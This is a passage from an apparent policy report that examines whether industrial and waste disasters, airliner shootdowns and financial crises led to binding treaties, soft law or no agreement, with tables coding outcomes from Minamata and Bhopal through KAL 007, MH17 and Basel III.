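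The Ban Amendment took another 24 years to enter into force, partly because the parties disagreed about how many ratifications it needed. The convention required three quarters of the parties but didn't make clear whether to count only the parties of 1995 or also those that had joined since. Including later members would have kept raising the target as membership grew. In 2011 the parties chose to count only those of 1995, in a decision reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*. That set the target at 66 of the original 87, which Croatia's ratification met in September 2019. The ban took effect on 5 December.

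The amendment binds only the states that have ratified it, which numbered 97 at the time. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Russia and India had not ratified it, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019). Most EU countries had, but EU law had imposed a similar ban on them since the 1990s, so the amendment changed less in practice than its long delay might suggest.

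### The Probo Koala

In August 2006 contractors in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, took more than 500 cubic metres of toxic waste from the tanker *Probo Koala* and dumped it around the city at night, often near farms or water supplies. Chasek reports at least 15 deaths, and UNEP reports 17. More than 100,000 people sought medical treatment. The commodity trader Trafigura, which had chartered the ship, disputes that the waste could have caused deaths.

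The main failure was in enforcement, because the dumping happened 14 years after the Basel Convention entered into force and EU law already prohibited such exports to Africa. In 2010 a Dutch court fined Trafigura for illegally exporting the waste from Amsterdam, where the ship had first tried to unload it.

The case also exposed a gap between treaties. The waste came from washing a petroleum product with caustic soda on board, and the Basel Convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers its discharge. In 2012 IMO amended the main treaty on ship safety to ban production processes during voyages. This may well have been a response to the *Probo Koala*, but Chasek's history does not mention the amendment and credits the parties only with later plans and guidelines. This report provisionally codes the dumping as "no agreement". If IMO's drafting record confirms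 the link, the code should be "binding amendment".

### Minamata and the mercury treaty

Doctors at Minamata in southern Japan identified an outbreak of an unknown nervous disease in 1956. The cause was methylmercury, which a chemical factory had released into the bay, where it built up in fish. Thousands of people fell ill. The factory continued to discharge mercury until 1968, and no treaty on mercury followed for decades.

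The Minamata Convention of October 2013 bans new mercury mines, phases out many products that contain mercury, and requires controls on emissions from coal plants and other sources. States adopted it near Minamata and named it after the disaster, and its preamble refers to the lessons of Minamata disease, so it easily passes the tracing test. But it came 57 years after doctors identified the outbreak, far outside the ten-year window.

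In the meantime, evidence had grown that mercury is an international problem. Minamata had looked like a local case of a factory poisoning a bay. In 2002 a global assessment for UNEP described how mercury from coal burning and other sources travels long distances through the air and ends up in fish, including in the Arctic. Eriksen and Perrez (2014), in *The Minamata Convention*, say these findings led Norway and Switzerland to propose a binding agreement in 2003.

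The United States opposed a binding mercury treaty for years, according to Legal Planet's *A new treaty on global mercury* (2013). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 October 2008* (2008) records that governments were still considering three voluntary options alongside a binding one that month. Barack Obama became president in January 2009, and on 16 February an American official told a UNEP meeting in Nairobi that his government would help lead work on a "global legally binding instrument".

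Four days after the United States reversed its position, more than 140 countries agreed to negotiate a legally binding mercury treaty. NRDC's *U.N. Reaches Landmark Agreement to Reduce Global Mercury Pollution* (2009) says the American reversal influenced China and India to change their positions too, though NRDC had campaigned for the treaty and had reason to emphasize its success. Canada also changed its position when the United States did, according to the Fram Forum (2019). *Why negotiate a legally binding mercury convention?* (Andresen, Rosendal and Skjærseth, 2013) also gives weight to new information from UNEP about how serious mercury pollution was.

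States considered a mercury treaty because of the evidence, and they agreed to negotiate in 2009 rather than several years earlier largely because of the 2008 American election. The Minamata disaster also mattered because it had shown doctors what methylmercury in fish does to people, but that knowledge had been available since the 1960s, so it does not explain the timing.

### Accidents at plants, warehouses and dams

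The waste in the missing barrels came from an accident on 10 July 1976, when a reactor at Seveso overheated and released a cloud of dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but the authorities evacuated 736 people from the worst-affected zone, and about 81,000 animals died or had to be killed, according to the French accident database ARIA. The European Community responded with the Seveso Directive of 1982, which required companies to identify major hazards and prepare for accidents. The directive does not count as a binding international agreement here because it is EU legislation.

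The explosion is coded as having produced no agreement, because the Basel Convention came 13 years later and addressed the waste trade. Counting the explosion and the barrels as one event would remove the barrels from the tally of events that led to an agreement.

Gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2–3 December 1984 killed several thousand people within days. Some estimates of the eventual death toll exceed 15,000. In June 1993 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents. The convention is generally traced to Bhopal and other chemical disasters of the period. Bhopal therefore counts as a disaster that led to a new treaty, although few states have ratified it.

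A fire on 1 November 1986 at a warehouse near Basel owned by Sandoz, a chemical company, did far less harm but led to a more widely accepted treaty. Water from the firefighters' hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish for more than 400 km downstream, in several countries. The next year, the Rhine states agreed on a voluntary clean-up programme. In a survey of environmental disasters, Talkova also links the fire to cooperation in the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

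UNECE's members adopted a convention on the cross-border effects of industrial accidents in March 1992. States must identify dangerous sites near their borders, tell neighbouring countries about them, and warn those countries if an accident happens. These duties resemble those of the 1986 nuclear conventions but also cover prevention.

The next large spill into a shared European river came on 30 January 2000, when a dam broke at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania. About 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide flowed into Hungary and Yugoslavia. The EU tightened its laws on mining waste, and in 2003 UNECE's members adopted a protocol on liability that has never entered into force. The spill still counts as a "new treaty" case because the tally counts treaties once they are adopted.

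A much deadlier dam failure at Brumadinho, Brazil, killed 270 people in January 2019 but did not pollute another country. UNEP, a mining industry body and a group of investors published a voluntary standard for such dams in 2020. The standard barely counts as soft law, because companies adopt it rather than states.

No known agreement has followed the Beirut explosion of 4 August 2020, in which about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a port warehouse caught fire and exploded, killing more than 200 people. The chemical had arrived on a foreign ship whose owner abandoned it, but Lebanese officials, who had left the chemical in the port for years, received most of the blame.

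### Why Bhopal produced so little

Bhopal led to a new ILO convention, which requires employers to assess hazards and plan for emergencies. It also requires states that have banned a dangerous process at home to make that information available to importing countries. The convention does not address the most international aspect of the accident, which was that an American company, Union Carbide, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. It neither requires companies to apply the same safety standards abroad as at home nor lets victims sue a parent company in its own country.

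One likely reason is that the gas did not cross a border. Germany and the Netherlands had a direct interest in how Switzerland stored chemicals because they were downstream, but no government outside India had the same interest in how India regulated its factories. Countries with similar plants could change their own laws, as the United States did in 1986 by requiring companies to disclose their toxic releases.

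This cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm at Koko also stayed mostly within one country. The waste at Koko had crossed a border, which gave governments an obvious place to impose controls, whereas Bhopal involved foreign investment and technology. Rich states did not want to be held responsible for their companies' subsidiaries, and many poorer ones wanted the investment and were wary of foreign control over their industry. United Nations talks on a code of conduct for multinational companies, which began in the 1970s, collapsed in 1992.

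The Indian government also pursued Bhopal mainly as a claim for damages. It sued Union Carbide in New York, but the court sent the case back to India in 1986, and the two sides settled for $470 million in 1989. Victims' groups thought the settlement was far too small, and it left other governments with nothing to negotiate.

### The outcomes

Six of the 11 events (55%) led to binding agreements, or four (36%) if the Basel Convention counts only once. Both rates are much higher than those for nuclear accidents or tanker spills, but less reliable, because the events did not come from an independent list. A full list of deadly chemical accidents would probably give a far lower rate.

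| Event | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Minamata, 1956 | None within ten years; Minamata Convention, 2013 | No agreement |
| Seveso explosion, 1976 | None traced; European directive, 1982 | No agreement |
| Missing Seveso barrels, 1982–83 | Basel Convention, 1989 (shared) | New treaty |
| Bhopal, 1984 | ILO convention, 1993 | New treaty |
| Khian Sea, 1986–88 | Basel Convention, 1989 (shared) | New treaty |
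| Sandoz, 1986 | UNECE convention, 1992 | New treaty |
| Koko, 1988 | Basel Convention, 1989 (shared); Bamako Convention, 1991 | New treaty |
| Baia Mare, 2000 | UNECE liability protocol, 2003 (not in force) | New treaty |
| Probo Koala, 2006 | None traced; possible link to ship-safety rules of 2012 | No agreement |
| Brumadinho, 2019 | Voluntary standard, 2020; window open until 2029 | Soft law |
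| Beirut, 2020 | None traced; window open until 2030 | No agreement |

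## Airliners shot down in international flight

Shooting down an airliner on an international route usually kills citizens of several countries, unlike the gas leak at Bhopal. Their governments can demand an explanation from the state that fired, but states have changed a treaty in response to only one of the ten shootdowns on the event list.

All ten happened after December 1944, when states signed the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the United Nations agency for the field. The original text required governments to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they made rules for military ones. It did not specify whether their forces could fire on an airliner that had strayed across a border.

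### The first four shootdowns

Chinese fighters shot down a Cathay Pacific airliner off Hainan in July 1954 and killed ten of the 18 people on board. A year later El Al flight 402, from Vienna to Tel Aviv, strayed into Bulgaria, where two fighters shot it down and killed all 58. In 1955 the UN General Assembly called on states to prevent such attacks, and ICAO began to study the problem.

According to Huang's *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (2009), the agency found the next year that some national laws allowed forces to shoot down an aircraft without warning if it lacked clearance or had left its corridor. It also found that some governments thought it was always illegal to shoot down an unarmed civil aircraft, while others denied that any such rule existed.

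In February 1973 the crew of Libyan Arab Airlines flight 114 got lost in bad weather over the Israeli-occupied Sinai, and Israeli fighters shot the plane down, killing 108 people. ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, condemned Israel before anyone had investigated. In April 1978 a Soviet fighter fired on Korean Air Lines flight 902 near Murmansk, killing two passengers. The pilot landed on a frozen lake.

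None of these four shootdowns is known to have led to a treaty or guidelines. The 1955 and 1973 resolutions don't count as soft law, for the same reason that routine World Health Assembly resolutions don't.

### KAL 007

Korean Air Lines flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and drifted far north of its route, over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. Investigators concluded the crew had probably set the navigation system wrongly. A Soviet fighter shot the plane down on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union did not admit the attack at first, then claimed the plane had been spying.

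On 12 September the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on the attack. Three days later ICAO's governing Council, where no state has a veto, met in a special session and ordered an investigation. In March 1984 the ICAO Council condemned the use of force against the airliner.

ICAO then called an extraordinary session of its Assembly to amend the Chicago Convention. On 10 May 1984, just over eight months after the shootdown, the Assembly adopted a new Article 3 *bis*. The vote was unanimous, according to ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984), so even the Soviet Union did not oppose it. Huang describes the article as the culmination of a long discussion that the Korean disaster made urgent, which is enough to pass the tracing test.

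### What Article 3 *bis* prohibits

Under the first paragraph, states may not fire on civil aircraft in flight. If their forces intercept an airliner, they must not endanger it or the people on board.

In return, the other paragraphs let a government order an aircraft to land if it flies over the country without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that someone is misusing it. The aircraft must obey, and its home state must punish crews that do not. States must also prohibit the deliberate misuse of their civil aircraft, for example for spying. Even if a state fails to do so, others may not fire on its airliners.

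The article's one explicit exception is that it does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence against an armed attack. It is disputed whether that right covers shooting down a hijacked airliner being used as a weapon, as on 11 September 2001.

A second possible exception is Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' freedom of action in war, or in a national emergency that they have reported to ICAO. Read literally, it could suspend the ban when airliners are in most danger. Huang argues that the ban would still apply because it is also customary law, which Article 89 does not affect. Governments have acted as if he were right, in that several have invoked the article for other purposes, but none had used it to justify shooting down a civil aircraft by the time he wrote.

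### A new duty or an old one

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban was new. Two who took part in the drafting, Gilbert Guillaume and Michael Milde, thought it only recorded a rule that already bound every state. The wording supports them. An early draft said that each state "undertakes to refrain", which is how states accept a new obligation, but in the final text they "recognize" that every state must refrain. No government that had shot down an airliner had claimed an unlimited right to do so without warning.

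John Augustin, an ICAO official, concluded that the older customary law was looser and allowed a state to fire as a last resort if an aircraft threatened important security interests, its crew had ignored warnings, and the force was proportionate. He thought that before 1984 a state could lawfully have shot down a private plane whose pilot was photographing military bases to sell the pictures and ignored every order to land. Article 3 *bis* forbids this because taking photographs isn't an armed attack.

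Augustin's view seems more convincing, given how many national laws allowed shooting in the 1950s. KAL 007 is coded as a binding amendment either way, because even if the ban itself was old, the duties to publish interception rules and to punish disobedient crews were new treaty obligations.

The amendment needed 102 ratifications and entered into force on 1 October 1998, more than 14 years after its adoption. By July 2008, 138 of ICAO's 190 members were parties to it.

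### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for a fighter diving towards them. Article 3 *bis* was not yet in force, and the United States had not ratified it.

Iran asked ICAO's Council to condemn the shootdown. The United States replied that it had admitted the mistake, cooperated with investigators and offered compensation, so condemnation would be "unconscionable". Kenya objected that the Council had condemned a similar act before and would lose credibility if it did not condemn this one. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia proposed wording that condemned this particular act but lost the vote. The final resolution only restated the Council's general policy of condemning the use of weapons against civil aircraft.

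Israel had offered much the same defence in 1973 (an honest error, regret and compensation), but the Assembly had still condemned Israel. According to Huang, ICAO votes on shootdowns have often followed political blocs.

Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Settlements like this one bind the governments that make them, but they are not counted here because they create no rule for future conduct.

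Ukraine also paid compensation after its missile hit Siberia Airlines flight 1812 over the Black Sea in October 2001, but no new rule followed. The families received about $200,000 for each of the 78 people killed.

### MH17 in three courts and a council

A Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies any involvement. The shootdown is on the event list because the weapon belonged to a state.

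In July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international criminal tribunal on the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens, held a trial under its own law instead. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in absentia, sentenced them to life imprisonment, and acquitted a fourth man.

Ukraine had meanwhile sued Russia at the ICJ under a treaty on the financing of terrorism. The court ruled in January 2024 that the treaty covered money but not weapons, so it did not decide who was responsible for MH17. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025, in a judgment that Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, calls a landmark.

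The case most closely connected to Article 3 *bis* went to ICAO. Australia and the Netherlands filed it in March 2022, and Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations under air law, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between members. *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a report from Russia's state news agency, TASS, dates the formal decision to 30 June 2025 and says the Council also told Russia to negotiate over reparations.

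Russia appealed the ICAO Council's MH17 decision to the ICJ in September 2025 and filed its written argument on 29 June 2026. It argues that the Council relied on the Dutch investigation instead of conducting its own, and that Ukraine should have closed its airspace. A Russian official told РИА Новости that the Netherlands and Australia must now reply in writing before the court holds hearings, which usually take a long time (*Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 5 November 2026 (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026).

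### PS752 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. It denied responsibility for three days, then said its forces had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the ICJ in 2023 and to ICAO's Council in 2024. In March 2025 the Council rejected Iran's argument that the Council had no jurisdiction, and Iran appealed the decision to the ICJ. Neither dispute is known to have produced a final ruling on Iran's responsibility.

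On 25 December 2024 a Russian air defence missile damaged Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 as it approached Grozny. The crew flew the plane across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane and promised compensation.

These cases enforce existing law rather than create new law. That is partly a sign of success, because once Article 3 *bis* was in force, governments needed someone to apply the ban on shooting at airliners rather than another ban.

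But the ban does little to prevent the most common kind of recent shootdown. The Soviet Union fired on a plane in 1983 for crossing its border, whereas in most later cases the people firing apparently mistook an airliner for something else. A more useful rule might require states to close their airspace when anyone is likely to fire missiles there. Ukraine had closed the sky over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. Iran kept Tehran's airport open while its air defences were on alert.

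No treaty clearly requires a state to close its airspace over a conflict zone. After MH17, ICAO published guidance on assessing the risks of flying over or near conflict zones, so the shootdown is coded as soft law. ICAO's technical standards now also require airlines to assess these risks. If the adoption record confirms that this standard was adopted in response to MH17, the code should change to "binding amendment", although a state can exempt itself by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ.

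### Hijackers and bombers

One explanation for this record is that states agree more readily to rules that bind other people than to rules that bind themselves. The several treaties they have adopted on attacks on aviation by hijackers and terrorists offer a way to test this.

Hijackers seized dozens of airliners a year at the end of the 1960s. In September 1970 Palestinian militants took several to a desert airstrip in Jordan and blew them up. ICAO already had a draft treaty, and states adopted the Hague Convention that December. It requires each party to make hijacking a serious crime and either extradite a hijacker found on its territory or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The Montreal Convention of September 1971 extended these duties to sabotage, after attacks such as the bombing of a Swissair flight in February 1970, which killed 47 people. After gunmen attacked the airports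 of Rome and Vienna in 1985, states added a protocol on violence at airports in 1988.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The bomb contained Semtex, a plastic explosive that airport equipment could not easily detect. In March 1991 states adopted a convention that requires manufacturers to add a chemical marker to plastic explosives. The marker gives off a vapour that detectors can pick up.

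The Hague Convention took ten months to enter into force and the Montreal Convention took 16 months, while Article 3 *bis* took 14 years. Most of this gap probably comes from procedure, so it supports the explanation less strongly than it appears to. The two conventions needed only ten ratifications each, but an amendment to the Chicago Convention needs ratification by two thirds of ICAO's members. Another amendment, a largely uncontroversial one on who supervises leased aircraft, took almost 17 years.

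The number of treaties alone doesn't show how often each kind of attack led to one. There have been more than 80 bomb attacks on airliners and many hundreds of hijackings, so the share of those attacks that led to a treaty may well be lower than the share of shootdowns that did.

The explosives convention provides better evidence, because the same text sets different terms for governments and everyone else. Parties had three years to use up, mark or destroy unmarked explosives in civilian hands, but 15 years for those held by their armies and police. Explosives already built into authorized military devices are exempt. States therefore set looser terms for themselves, but they still accepted some limits, as they had with Article 3 *bis*.

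The Montreal Convention has also bound the states that drafted it, perhaps more than they expected. Iran relied on it against the United States over flight 655, and the United States replied that the convention did not cover the acts of armed forces. Canada and its partners now rely on the same convention against Iran.

### The outcomes

One of the ten shootdowns (10%) led to a binding agreement, or two (20%) if the new standard on conflict zones that followed MH17 counts as one. The list leaves out a Hungarian airliner that crashed off Beirut in 1975, because nobody has established that a missile hit it. It also leaves out an Afghan airliner that Pakistani forces shot down in 1988, because it was on a domestic flight when it strayed across the border.

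| Event | State whose weapon hit it | Deaths | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathay Pacific, 1954 | China | 10 | None traced | No agreement |
| El Al 402, 1955 | Bulgaria | 58 | None traced | No agreement |
| Libyan Arab 114, 1973 | Israel | 108 | None within ten years | No agreement |
| KAL 902, 1978 | Soviet Union | 2 | None traced | No agreement |
| KAL 007, 1983 | Soviet Union | 269 | Article 3 *bis*, 1984 | Binding amendment |
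| Iran Air 655, 1988 | United States | 290 | None traced; compensation, 1996 | No agreement |
| Siberia 1812, 2001 | Ukraine | 78 | None traced; compensation | No agreement |
| MH17, 2014 | Russia (denied) | 298 | ICAO guidance on conflict zones | Soft law |
| PS752, 2020 | Iran | 176 | None traced; window open until 2030 | No agreement |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Russia | 38 | None traced; window open until 2034 | No agreement |

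The main count excludes the attacks below, which are here because treaties followed them.

| Event | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings of the late 1960s and 1970 | Hague Convention, 1970 | New treaty |
| Swissair bombing, 1970 | Montreal Convention, 1971 | New treaty |
| Rome and Vienna airport attacks, 1985 | Protocol on violence at airports, 1988 | New treaty |
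| Lockerbie, 1988 | Plastic explosives convention, 1991 | New treaty |

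## Financial crises

The main international rules for bank regulation are not treaties, so they do not need ratification, which long delayed the ban on shooting at airliners. Bank regulators began writing these rules after Bankhaus Herstatt, a small West German bank, failed on 26 June 1974.

### Herstatt and the missing dollars

Herstatt had lost heavily by speculating on exchange rates. A currency trade involves two payments, and in 1974 banks made them in different countries at different times of day. Suppose a New York bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million. It paid the marks in Germany during the German business day and expected the dollars in New York a few hours later, but the German supervisor closed Herstatt in between. By then Herstatt had received the marks it had bought two days earlier, according to the ECB's *More than thirty years after the “Herstatt”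 case, foreign exchange settlement risk* (2007). The dollars never arrived, so the New York bank became one of many creditors of a bankrupt firm.

Banks from New York to Singapore lost about $620 million when Herstatt failed in 1974, according to American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011). The failure also disrupted payments between healthy banks. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes a chain reaction in which banks in different countries delayed paying each other.

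The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, met in the autumn of 1974. They considered an early-warning system for future crises but settled for an informal exchange of information, according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*. At the end of that year they also set up a committee of bank supervisors, now called the Basel Committee. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

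In 1975 the Committee issued the Concordat, a paper on how supervisors should divide responsibility for banks that operate abroad so that none escaped supervision. For a foreign branch, the supervisor in the bank's home country was mainly responsible for checking that the bank was solvent, and the host country's supervisor for checking that the branch had enough cash. No government signed or ratified the Concordat, and the Basel Committee (2025) states that its decisions "have no legal force". Herstatt therefore counts as having led to soft law.

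The Concordat did not fix the gap between the two payments. Central banks and large commercial banks worked on that separately, and a system that settles both sides of a trade together opened only in 2002. Many trades still don't use such a system, and Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk* reports that only about a third of currency transactions are fully protected from the risk.

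### The debt crisis and the 1988 accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries soon followed. Some of the largest American banks had lent these countries more than the banks' entire capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Congress told American regulators to raise capital requirements. American banks complained that this would lose them business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, so Congress also told the regulators to persuade other countries to raise theirs.

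Talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint proposal. Other countries' banks needed access to New York and London, so their regulators had good reason to negotiate before the two centres applied their standard to everyone. A similar threat later spread double-hull tankers through a treaty amendment, but the banking talks produced a voluntary accord. Pressure from a large market can therefore explain why states agree without explaining the legal form they choose.

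The Basel Committee released the Basel Capital Accord in July 1988. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* links it to the wish for equal terms of competition and to the debt crisis, which had heightened concern that the main international banks were running short of capital. Banks were to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

The weights reflect how likely each kind of asset was thought to be to lose value. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets:

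| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds of rich countries | $20 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $30 billion | 50% | $15 billion |
| Loans to companies | $50 billion | 100% | $50 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $65 billion |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of its $65 billion in risk-weighted assets, or $5.2 billion. If it has only $4.5 billion, its ratio is 6.9%. To reach 8%, it can raise another $700 million from investors, or it can replace $8.75 billion of company loans with government bonds, which lowers its risk-weighted assets to $56.25 billion. Both options are expensive, so this voluntary rule could be more demanding for a bank than many of the treaties in this report are for a state.

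The Basel Committee reported that the large international banks of the Group of Ten met its 8% capital minimum by September 1993. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually introduced the rule, including many that had no seat on the Committee.

### The Asian crisis and 2008

Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and the resulting panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other countries. In 1999 the G7 governments created the Financial Stability Forum, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information about dangers to the whole financial system. It promoted a set of 12 existing standards on matters such as bank supervision and accounting, none of them binding. East Asian governments agreed in 2000 on a network of emergency currency swaps. In 2014 they signed a treaty to give the network's monitoring office legal status,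 but this was 17 years after the crisis began, outside the ten-year window.

Banks entered the crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too little cash, and the failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 set off a worldwide panic. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, began meeting regularly. In April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a broader mandate. However, the FSB's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

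The Basel Committee issued Basel III in December 2010, just over two years after Lehman Brothers failed. The new standards raised the usual minimum for bank capital, including a buffer, from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets and required much more of it to be common equity, which absorbs losses most reliably. They also added a leverage ratio of 3%, which doesn't depend on risk weights. A bank that held only government bonds would have needed no capital under the 1988 accord, but now needs $3 billion for every $100 billion of assets. Other rules require banks to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

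The 2008 financial crisis contributed to one binding text, an amendment to the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that changed how members choose its executive board. The IMF's governors approved it in December 2010. The main reason for the amendment was the growing weight of emerging economies, though the G20 had taken up the issue during the crisis. This report codes the crisis as having produced soft law because the amendment did not regulate the conduct that caused the crisis.

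### March 2020 and the failures of 2023

When COVID-19 reached Europe and the United States, investors rushed to sell even safe assets for cash, and central banks had to buy huge quantities of bonds. The Basel Committee's oversight body postponed the last parts of Basel III by a year, to January 2023, so that banks could concentrate on the emergency. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board published policy proposals for money market funds, which had suffered heavy withdrawals, and each country could choose which to adopt.

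Silicon Valley Bank failed in California in March 2023, and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse nine days later. The Basel standards were written for internationally active banks, and the United States had exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size from several of them. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the end, but its customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. A treaty with the same contents as the Basel standards would probably not have saved either bank. The Basel Committee took the failures into account when it revised its principles for bank supervision in 2024. Coding the failures as having produced soft law is generous, because that revision had begun before the banks failed.

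### Why regulators chose soft law

Central bankers and supervisors negotiate these rules. They usually have no authority to sign treaties for their governments, but they can change what banks must do at home. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes how the Basel Committee develops guidelines by consensus and encourages members to use whatever authority they have to enact them. The negotiators' limited authority explains why the rules began as a voluntary text, but not why governments kept them voluntary. Technical experts also draft shipping and nuclear conventions, which diplomats then adopt. The G20 leaders endorsed Basel III in person in November 2010 and could have asked for a treaty.

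The need to revise financial rules often, another common argument, counts only against treaties that require ratification of every change. The Committee amended the 1988 accord three times by 1996, replaced it with Basel II in 2004 and started again after 2008. Such a treaty would have fallen behind. Tacit acceptance lets IMO change binding rules quickly, as it did for double hulls, and states could have created a similar procedure for banks if they had wanted one.

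A treaty may also seem unnecessary when markets and national laws enforce the standards. Lenders and trading partners may charge a poorly capitalized bank more, and a country can refuse to admit foreign banks whose supervision it does not trust. Once a national regulator has adopted a Basel standard, banks there must obey it as they would any other law, even though states have no binding duty to one another to apply it. But competition can also reward leniency, since lower capital requirements may let a country's banks lend or trade more cheaply.

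The remaining explanation is that large financial centres wanted to stay free to depart from international standards. Because the standards are not binding, the United States or the EU can shape them and still depart from them at home without breaking international law or needing anyone's permission. Their treatment of the last parts of Basel III suggests that they value this freedom highly.

### How far countries have followed Basel III

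The Committee completed Basel III in 2017, apart from a final revision of its rules on trading losses, and set 1 January 2023 as the starting date. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the necessary rules, but only 47% had put them all into effect (Basel Committee, 2026). The revised standards on credit and operational risk were in effect in about 85% of jurisdictions, while those on market risk, which covers losses on assets that banks trade, were in effect in just over 40%.

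American regulators under President Biden proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by 19%, according to Roland (2026) in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. Critics said the rules would make loans more expensive and handicap American banks abroad, while supporters considered them crucial for stability. The regulators never finalized them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. In March 2026, regulators proposed a new version, which Roland says would lower requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%. The two figures are not quite comparable because the second includes changes to a surcharge and to stress tests.

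The Federal Reserve argues in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital under the proposals would remain substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month.

The EU has applied all of Basel III except the market risk rules since January 2025. It postponed those for two years, the longest delay its law allowed. In June 2026 the Commission adopted adjustments for 2027–2029, including a multiplier to offset the extra capital some banks would need. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains that other major jurisdictions were late and that European banks should not suffer for it. The Commission also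 planned permanent changes (Wilkes 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Banks can compete across borders most easily in the trading that the market risk rules cover, so each government loses most by applying these rules before others do.

The Committee can use only publicity and peer pressure to stop this. Since 2012 it has reviewed whether members' laws match its standards. In December 2014 its reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but no penalty followed. It is not due to review EU and US laws against its newest risk-weighting rules until the second quarter of 2029, more than 11 years after it completed most of those rules.

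A treaty might have discouraged these delays, because a late government would have been breaking a promise to the others. It could also have required everyone to start on the same day. But American ratification would have needed two thirds of the Senate, and the United States has stayed out of the Basel Convention on waste and the oil compensation funds. If it had stayed out of a capital treaty too, European governments would have had the same reason to hesitate. Article 3 *bis* and the Ban Amendment took longer to enter into force than most of Basel III has taken to reach most members. For the basic capital rules, soft law has probably worked at least as well as a treaty would have. Soft law has done worse on market risk, though it is uncertain whether the main financial centres would have ratified anything stricter.

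### The euro-area treaties

Governments chose binding terms in the euro-area crisis. In late 2009 Greece revealed that its budget deficit was far larger than it had reported, and by 2011 investors were demanding high interest rates from Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy as well. These countries could not print euros or devalue their currency, so they needed loans from their neighbours, above all Germany.

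In February 2012 the 17 euro-area states signed a treaty that created the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund able to lend up to €500 billion. Members promised it €700 billion of capital, including about €190 billion from Germany, but paid in only €80 billion. They must supply the rest if the fund calls for it, which is why it can borrow cheaply. A country that borrows from the fund must accept conditions, such as budget cuts or bank reforms.

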